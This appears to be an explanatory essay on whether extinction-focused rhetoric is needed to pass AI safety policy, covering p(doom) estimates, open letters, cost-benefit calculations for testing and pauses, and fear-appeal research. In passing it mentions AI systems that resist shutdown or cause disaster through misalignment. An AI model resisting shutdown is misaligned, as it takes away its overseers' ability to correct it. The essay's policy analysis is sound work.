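# Is doom rhetoric needed to win serious AI risk policy?

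## What is doom rhetoric, and what might it be needed for?

Doom rhetoric is public language that leads with human extinction, or an equally severe catastrophe, from artificial intelligence (AI) and presents it as likely or near. Most people who use it want governments to strictly regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Others who want strict regulation avoid this language because they think arguments about jobs, fraud, children or national security can get the same laws passed. Some of them also think that talk of extinction does harm. The dispute became widely visible in 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads began signing joint warnings.

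People on all sides often confuse three things: believing that an AI catastrophe is likely, saying so, and saying so in alarming language. A researcher who privately puts the odds at one in five might lobby for a rule on incident reports and never mention the figure. She might give the figure to a legislative committee, along with her reasons for doubting it. Or she might tell a television audience that the labs are about to kill their children. Her belief is the same in each case. An objection to the television appearance is not an objection to the testimony, and neither objection affects whether her estimate is right.

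### Existential risk and p(doom)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defined it as a risk that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently destroy its chances of a desirable future. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives at least for a while, but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. Philosophers still disagree about the exact boundary, as Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) pointed out. Journalists use "doom" more loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses it as a catch-all that includes terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, systems that resist shutdown, and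 AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow.

P(doom) is a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand on rationalist internet forums around 2009 and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, New Humanist reported in its Winter 2025 edition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such a catastrophe was less likely than an asteroid strike. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has put the probability at 10% to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it above 95%.

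Most of these figures aren't comparable. Some cover a decade and others a century. Some assume that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while others include the chance that nobody does. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Estimates that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave in 2023 show how much the wording matters. He put about 20% on human extinction as a result of building powerful AI, and about 50% on humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building it. Either number could be reported as his p(doom). Hinton also has two estimates. His own impression alone puts the risk at over 50%, but he lowers it to 10% to 20% once he allows for the views of colleagues who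 disagree with him.

The line between stating a belief and using doom rhetoric depends partly on the audience, so a researcher can alarm people without using alarming words. Axios observed that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, whereas almost nobody would board an aircraft on those odds. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her estimate, which was 15%, according to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*.

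### Who calls whom a doomer

People with such worries are usually called "doomers", but the label is a poor guide to what they think. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* lists three views that attract it. The mildest is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify trade-offs to prevent it. Many AI researchers and some heads of AI labs hold this view. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hold a stronger one, that extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The third view is that extinction is inevitable and resistance is pointless. This is roughly what "doomer" means in arguments about climate change, but few people who worry about AI believe it.

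Mostly outsiders use the word "doomer." TechTarget found that it is more often a pejorative than a self-label, and the forum post *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* makes the same observation from inside the AI safety community. Its author had assumed that the word meant a p(doom) above 80% or so, but asked around at a party and found that people's definitions differed. The author's larger complaint is that the label turns a belief, which evidence can change, into an identity that people defend. People also apply the label to companies. Newton (2026) recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the journalist Kevin Roose once described Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most powerful models, as the "white-hot center of AI doomerism."

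Rob Bensinger has proposed replacing "doomer" with labels for how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is: "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from 20% to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The terms haven't caught on, but they have the advantage of measuring only probability, and Bensinger has separate words for what people want done. "Doomer" blurs the two, so a person who favours a ban on superintelligence sounds as if they must expect the end of the world.

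### From the pause letter to September 2026

The first of the big public warnings was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. FLI counted 27,565 signatures by early May. The letter never uses the word "extinction", though people remember it as a doom document. Its rhetorical questions begin with propaganda and lost jobs before reaching nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". When critics accused FLI of ignoring present harms, the institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it had also worked on those and that the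 two concerns are compatible.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble that DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, the organisers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short text would open up discussion. The statement leads with extinction but gives no probability or date, so it meets only half of the definition of doom rhetoric, which also requires presenting extinction as likely or near.

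On 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title alone is about as clear an example of doom rhetoric as exists, and the publisher's description likens superintelligence to a "global suicide bomb". In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI said it wanted everyone talking about the situation, not only policymakers and technical people, because it believed the world could act if more people understood.

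Five weeks later, on 22 October 2025, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. By the end of the month it had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Another signatory stressed in Asia Times that this went much further than the temporary pause called for in 2023. But the framing, meaning which aspect of the issue the message put first, was milder. The statement does not mention extinction, and FLI's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026),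 lists economic displacement first among the dangers and extinction last. One signatory, the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal, objected to casting the discussion as "so called doomers" against optimists.

The two short statements show that strong language and strong policy don't have to appear together. The 2023 signatories named the worst possible outcome but asked for no particular measure, while the 2025 signatories asked for one of the most drastic measures available without mentioning anyone dying.

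Campaigners kept trying to reach more people. By April 2026, some groups were recruiting online video makers who normally covered romance novels or tech tips to warn their followers about rogue AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, 2026). In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post drew 159 million views, by Newton's count, and the risk of extinction became mainstream news.

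### Two meanings of "needed"

The question of whether doom rhetoric is needed has two meanings that are easily confused. Belief in likely doom is *needed to justify* a policy if the policy would not be worth its costs without the claim that doom is likely. Doom rhetoric is *needed to motivate* a policy if people with power would not adopt the policy without that rhetoric, whether or not it is worth its costs. Justification depends on costs, benefits and probabilities, while motivation depends on how voters and legislators behave.

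A forum essay called *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* shows how the two come apart. Its author puts the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years at 2.76%, which is low by the standards of AI safety circles, and supports safety policy anyway. The main argument is a multiplication. Value humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion, about ten times what the world economy produces in a year. Then a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth

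$$\$10^{15} \times 0.001 = \$10^{12},$$

or $1 trillion. The essay stretches this a little when it concludes that anyone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand should pay the trillion. That holds only if the money removes the whole risk. But safety measures cost far less than a trillion dollars in most proposals, so the author has plenty of room for error, and on this reckoning nobody has to think doom likely in order to think the policy worthwhile.

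The same author is much less optimistic about getting the policy adopted. Regulation is popular in polls, the author concedes, but it lacks the salience to mobilise a mass movement or prompt most lawmakers to act. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter can favour AI rules and never let them decide a vote. A policy could therefore pass any sensible cost-benefit test and still not be adopted because too few people care enough about it, which is the problem users of doom rhetoric hope to solve.

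The essay's author predicts that once AI takes people's own jobs, their dislike of it will turn into "politically potent rage". Job loss, fraud and damage to children are near harms, meaning harms from AI that people already see or expect soon. If the prediction is right, near harms will provide the motive for serious policy and a small chance of extinction will provide the justification, so doom rhetoric won't be needed for either. Angry voters might also push through a ban on advanced AI over layoffs and electricity bills, even if those harms alone would not justify so drastic a step.

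The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, described two camps. Moderates like himself put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 15% or 30% and want incremental measures. MIRI's people seem to put it around 95% to 99% and want AI research stopped. Both camps say what they honestly believe, and both, "coincidentally", also think their own message is better public relations, which is why people find the two meanings hard to keep apart. Moderates expect caution to keep government and industry willing to listen. MIRI expects a public tired of hedged statements to respond to a blunt one. Each camp has an obvious motive to believe its own theory of persuasion, so its confidence is weak evidence about what works.

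### A ladder of policies

The answer may also differ from one policy to the next. Proposals for governing advanced AI form a rough ladder:

- *Disclosure rules.* Companies must tell the public or the state what they are doing. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in autumn 2025, requires transparency about safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents.
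- *Mandatory testing.* Developers must put their systems through safety tests, which outside experts may run or check. The pause letter's signatories wanted independent audits of this kind, though they did not spell out a law.
- *Licensing.* A developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a powerful system, and the regulator can refuse.
- *A halt on development.* This runs from the six-month pause of 2023 to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further still, with a treaty, inspections of large collections of AI chips, a ban on research into more efficient training and, in the last resort, military strikes on data centres in states that defy it.

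Stricter policies demand much greater sacrifices. A company can publish a safety protocol with some staff time. A long halt would delay any medical advances and economic growth that advanced AI might bring, and governments would have to enforce it against rivals with strong reasons to cheat. The least strict policies might therefore seem to need no belief in doom, and the strictest a great deal of it. Alexander's two camps fit that pattern well.

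The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, writes in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* that things might well turn out fine by accident even if nobody intervenes. She asks why anyone should need a guarantee of catastrophe before supporting a pause, and suspects that people who demand one are libertarians who would restrict developers only if harm were certain. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, so estimates of the probability of doom won't settle the matter.

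The rungs are less distinct than a list suggests. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the 2025 call for a prohibition but said, in a comment that Hardin included, that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing extinction. On his reading, the prohibition would allow development that met a very demanding safety standard, so a person could support it at a p(doom) far too low to justify a permanent ban.

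## Can AI safety policy be justified without believing that doom is likely?

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) explained why he thought AI would probably not kill everyone. A few days later, his *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* explained why he wanted safety policy anyway. His case for it has five premises, only one of which is the calculation that a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth $1 trillion.

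Humility is another reason to support safety policy without believing that doom is likely. Forecasting AI draws on computer science, economics, history and other fields, and nobody masters them all. Anyone who underestimates the risk also underestimates the value of safety work. People can overestimate the risk too, but an estimate near zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 0.1% but allow a one-in-ten chance that her reasoning is flawed, in which case she would put it at 5%. Her overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, which is six times her original figure.

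Robins also argues that too much caution sacrifices a finite amount of innovation, while too little could bring a "near-infinite loss". This is his weakest step, because an infinite loss would justify giving up anything for even a tiny reduction in risk. An infinite loss is also inconsistent with the $1 quadrillion value he places on humanity's survival. The argument works better if that value stays finite.

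His last two premises don't depend on a risk of extinction. He thinks some policies can both speed up useful AI and guard against harm, which would reduce the tradeoffs of acting. He also expects the public to demand regulation eventually, which would make bad rules the realistic alternative to good ones. Someone who accepts both premises could support moderate safety laws even with a p(doom) of zero.

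Robins has since changed his estimate of the probability of doom a great deal, but in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) he reaches nearly the same conclusion, that the risk warrants serious attention from policymakers whatever one's exact estimate.

### The arithmetic of a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis turns the multiplication into a general test. Write Δp for the amount by which a policy cuts the probability of catastrophe, V for the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C for the policy's full cost. The policy passes if

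$$\Delta p \times V > C.$$

US agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death, which can be used to calculate V. They estimate it from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or how much extra pay they demand for slightly riskier work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies use roughly that figure, called the "value of a statistical life", when they write safety rules. Multiplying it by 340 million Americans gives a V of $3.4 quadrillion, not counting people in other countries or people not yet born.

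Suppose a national testing regime for AI systems costs $10 billion. The cut in extinction risk that would pay for it is

$$\frac{\$10^{10}}{\$3.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.000003,$$

or about 3 in a million. A pause in development that cost the country $1.5 trillion, around 5% of a year's output, would pass if it cut the risk by about 1 in 2,300.

P(doom) enters the formula only through the cut in risk, which equals the total risk multiplied by the share that the policy removes. The table shows how large the total risk must be for each policy to break even.

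| Share of the risk removed | Total risk needed, $10 billion testing regime | Total risk needed, $1.5 trillion pause |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.0006% | 0.09% |
| One tenth | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| One hundredth | 0.03% | 4.4% |
| One thousandth | 0.3% | 44% |

The better someone expects a pause to work, the less likely doom has to be for them to justify it. Odds of 1 in 200 are enough for a person who thinks a pause would work fairly well, while someone who thinks it would barely help needs to put the odds close to 50%. Arguments that seem to be about p(doom) are often about whether the policy would have any effect.

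This method becomes unreliable when a policy costs a large share of national income, because the price of a statistical life comes from small payments against small risks. V is more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Martin and Pindyck (2017) also warn in *Death and Destruction* that a society facing five possible catastrophes may do best to avert only three, even if averting each one alone would be worth the cost. They treat the cost of averting a catastrophe as a permanent tax on consumption, and each such tax hurts more when there are others. A $10 billion testing regime is too small for this to matter much, but a trillion-dollar pause has to be weighed against protection from pandemics and nuclear war.

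### What two published estimates find

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the test to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 5% for full-scale nuclear war) to calculate a combined risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

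Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that cut plausible, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, a 0.1-point cut saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also suppose that the government pays everything up front and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use. The benefit is then worth $646 billion, still more than the cost. With the department's central value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate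 and the 0.5-point cut they think likely, the benefits exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1.

Only a small part of this package concerns AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance, and they propose no licensing and no pause. On their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself by cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. So the result strongly supports cheap measures but has little bearing on expensive ones. They point out that a $1 trillion programme with the same 0.1-point benefit would fail the test for the United States acting alone, though a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

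They prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would throw out any government that tried. Their own case for spending the money doesn't require doom to be likely, but they are less sure that a sound calculation will persuade anyone. Politicians have little incentive to work on such risks, and people who care about the risks may first have to describe catastrophe vividly to get the money spent.

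The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and cares only about her own life. If *s* is the share of income she should spend on safety, then

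$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones thinks η = 0.01, δ = 1% and *v* = 180 are reasonable low values, and their product is 1.8% of GDP.

His full model allows for diminishing returns. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline values are unchanged.

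These shares look too high, and the simple formula shows why. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per American, but cutting each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but charges his representative person for only one of the ten years of safety spending. Dividing by ten brings the rough figure of 1.8% down to about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year. That is still hundreds of times what Shulman and Thornley thought was being spent on preventing an AI catastrophe when they wrote, which was under $100 million.

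Jones also expects spending to reduce risk much less than Shulman and Thornley do. In his baseline, spending a full year of American output removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, so a given reduction costs about thirty times as much as they expect. Mitigation would then cost more than three times what it saves, even at a 1% risk, but it is well worth the money if Shulman and Thornley are right. Neither position requires believing that doom is likely. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" before wanting to act, and that a 1% risk would justify economically large measures.

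### Policies that need no extinction premise

Some people support many of the same rules without relying on the risk of extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, powerful technologies that took a long time to change how people work. They worry more about mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power than about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by pursuing something its developers never intended. They consider such misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

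Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Some of their proposals are broad, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets. Others build knowledge through research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government. They also propose early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They call all of these "no regret" policies, because the policies would help even if Narayanan and Kapoor have misjudged where AI is going. These policies include the three main provisions of California's Senate Bill 53.

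This route justifies milder policies but not stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread widely and that malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. If a few companies supplied everybody, one flaw could expose thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no way to measure the harm of breaking that principle.

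They returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to Downes, a blogger who disagrees with it, the essay objects that extraordinary interventions restrict activity because of merely anticipated harms, burden people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

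The first complaint would rule out a lot of ordinary regulation if taken strictly. Governments require all pilots to be licensed, including those who have never crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that everyone agrees planes crash, whereas people disagree about whether AI can cause a catastrophe of the relevant kind. That reply makes AI licensing harder to justify, but a higher p(doom) wouldn't help much. Their principle requires the state to have evidence that sceptics could not reasonably reject, and a regulator's private conviction that doom is 90% likely is not such evidence.

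Uncertainty alone can also justify AI safety policy. *Radical Optionality* starts from the premises that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, that nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, and that governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee it. If so, governments should start building those institutions now. This argument requires a real chance that governments will have to act quickly, but it holds even if the most likely future is a good one.

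People who disagree about how likely doom is can support the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers cooperate on this basis.

Two camps that barely agree on what AI is have still agreed on several safety policies. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI that automates its own research and quickly becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team, the AI Futures Project, called this disagreement "paradigmatic". In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why a middle ground was hard to find. Two months later, members of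 both camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and that current systems must not control critical infrastructure or weapons on their own. They also agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine systems during and after training, and governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to improve AI at great speed.

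The joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a July 2025 workshop where some of its contributors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. That is encouraging for disclosure and auditing, but the list of agreed policies includes neither licensing nor a pause. The two sides also shared a forecast that already looks doubtful. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but by August 2026 Robins was citing AI-driven breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science. The case for the policies doesn't depend on that forecast, since each camp had its own reasons for supporting them. Keeping the coalition together may be harder, because both camps agree that the "normal technology" picture fails if AI matching the best humans at almost everything arrives within the decade.

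*AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology, but allows that their policy conclusions may still be correct. Its reason is that AI is abnormal, so the West will need its defences to keep pace with its adversaries.

### Numbers that nobody can check

The cost-benefit argument requires an estimate of a change in probability, and there may be no good way to make one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the approach is unworkable for this reason. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules and the deck are known. For AI extinction, there are no past cases and no precise model. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of extinction risk with one that anyone with the records could check. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt worked out from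 parish records that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before the age of six.

Robins's revision shows how much these numbers depend on choices of method. In August 2026 he estimated a 42.22% chance of doom from his own reasoning about AI. He then looked at a survey of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, whose median estimate was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He gave their view a weight of 60% and arrived at 17.42%. If he had kept his 80% weight from the year before, the same inputs would have produced about 9%. Robins says that the weight is largely arbitrary and that most of the rise since 2025 came from changes to his method.

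Still, very low estimates also need support. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to threaten us, humanity might ban it, powerful systems might have goals that leave us alone, or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the others have, the risk is one in sixteen, or about 6%. For the risk to be one in a thousand, each would need a more than 80% chance of working, even if the other three had failed. The philosophers think that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence.

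A government can also work backwards from a policy's cost to the risk reduction that would justify it. It doesn't need to know p(doom) to ask whether a $10 billion testing regime would cut the risk by 3 in a million. Shulman and Thornley rely on this reasoning when they say that it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.88% would be high enough to justify testing. If the disaster killed everyone, that estimate would support the $1.5 trillion pause only if the pause removed about a twentieth of the risk. If the disaster killed a tenth of the population, the pause would have to remove about half of the risk.

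Working backwards has a problem, though. When the threshold is 3 in a million, almost any cheap proposal meets it if someone can suggest how it might help prevent extinction. Advocates could justify either banning openly released models or subsidising them this way. With a threshold that low, the calculation can't separate good policies from bad ones, so people have to argue about how each policy would reduce the risk.

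### Policies that might raise the risk

Everything so far assumes that the policy helps. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would help. In remarks carried by Encode, an AI advocacy group, she argued that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Requiring approval would not address those risks, and the public and outside experts would have to wait longer to examine a powerful system that the company already has.

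Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this objection. Defenders use AI to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, so a rule that keeps capable models from defenders could make everyone less safe if determined attackers trained their own.

Doubt about whether a policy raises or lowers risk weakens the case for expensive measures more than for cheap ones. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a measure lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.02 points. That is more than enough to justify a $10 billion programme, but not a $1.5 trillion pause, which would need a reduction of about 0.044 points. A higher p(doom) doesn't justify the pause by itself, because when the danger is larger, a policy that backfires can also do more harm. Evidence that the pause would lower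 the risk would strengthen the case for it.

This reasoning supports disclosure and incident reporting, because they can hardly raise the risk much and they help governments find out which stronger measures would lower it.

### Delay and the length of a halt

A pause also delays whatever good AI would have done, and that loss belongs in C with the lost output. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay means 300,000 more deaths, or a loss of $3 trillion at the usual dollar value per life. With the $1.5 trillion in lost output included, a one-year pause must cut extinction risk by about 0.13 percentage points to break even, which is three times the earlier requirement. A ten-year pause would cost $45 trillion and would have to cut the risk by about 1.3 points. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the total risk would have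 to be 13% for the pause to break even. These estimates are rough, but the required risk rises with the length of the pause.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio accepts that slowing down would delay benefits, but thinks the delay is worthwhile. He writes that if breakthroughs doubled life expectancy but came with a risk that everybody dies or loses their freedom, the bet would not be worth much. He says it might be better to cure cancer a bit later and use the time to learn how to control the risks.

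His second point is stronger than his first. A person who cared only about her own expected years of life would accept any risk of death below 50% if surviving doubled them. Jones got a less extreme version of this result in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, which asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. But in that paper, the only alternative to the gamble is giving up the benefits. A forum post that extends the paper allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. People who can have most of the benefits a few years later at lower risk have much less reason to gamble now.

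The head of PauseAI US is right, in *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, that nobody needs to be certain of catastrophe to favour a pause. A risk of a few per cent can be enough if people use the time well and rival countries don't simply carry on. Some advocates think voters would never accept so drastic a measure without hearing about extinction, but that is a claim about persuasion, and it could be true even if a pause would do several times more good than harm.

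A permanent ban is harder to justify, because it gives up the benefits for good. Suppose AI would lengthen people's remaining lives by a fraction *g* if it didn't kill them, and leave aside future generations. A ban then gives people more expected years only if

$$p(\text{doom}) > \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

If AI would double people's remaining life expectancy, a permanent ban is justified only if p(doom) is above 50%. If AI would add a tenth, the threshold is about 9%, and if it would add a hundredth, about 1%. So only people who expect very large benefits from AI, such as major medical advances, need to think doom is likely to support a permanent ban. Counting future generations could make all these thresholds much lower, but Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could adopt that argument.

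## Do frightening messages raise support for AI regulation?

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have studied *fear appeals*, messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Doom rhetoric is an extreme example. Most of the experiments concern smoking, HIV, cancer and vaccines, where frightened people can do something to protect themselves. In the few experiments on AI, frightening articles make people somewhat more supportive of regulation, but a more hopeful article about the same dangers does about as well. Fear may work better when the proposed policy is a pause.

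### How fear appeals work

Early research gave psychologists reasons to doubt the simplest theory, that more fear produces more change. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions to messages that make people anxious, which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953: people avoid thinking about the topic, turn on whoever is delivering the message, or forget the message and play down the threat. Janis and others came to think that a moderately frightening message would work better than a terrifying one.

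The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls it one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. It builds on an older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains, Witte brought fear itself back into the theory. In her model, someone who hears a warning goes through three steps:

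1. *She judges the threat.* She considers how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
2. *She judges her efficacy.* Efficacy is the belief that a proposed response would work and can be carried out. Psychologists call the belief that it would work "response efficacy", and a person's belief that she could do it "self-efficacy".
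3. *She controls either the danger or her fear.* If efficacy seems high, she does what the message recommends. If it seems low, she gets rid of the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating her.

No threat is more severe than extinction, but people may doubt that AI will harm them in particular. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% called it that risky for the average American (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

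Efficacy is a bigger problem. A smoker who fears lung cancer can quit, but someone who fears AI can't personally stop a company from training a model. She can call her representative, join a campaign or vote, but she will only bother if she believes that a law would restrain AI companies and that her own effort makes some difference. If she thinks China will build superintelligence whatever Congress does, Witte's model predicts that frightening her more will make her more likely to dismiss the message. On this theory, the worst message is that doom is certain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a frightening title, but the "if" implies that people can survive by not building it.

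Answering a survey question requires much less of people than political action does, so self-efficacy hardly matters. A message could therefore raise support for a law in a poll while leaving people convinced that they can do nothing to get it passed.

### What the meta-analyses found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 papers with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. To put the results on one scale, they used the standardised difference

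$$d = \frac{\text{average in fear group} - \text{average in comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person in the fear group ended up closer to the message's position than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, cautioned that fear appeals are no panacea because the effect is small, and advised against using fear alone (Medical Xpress, 2015).

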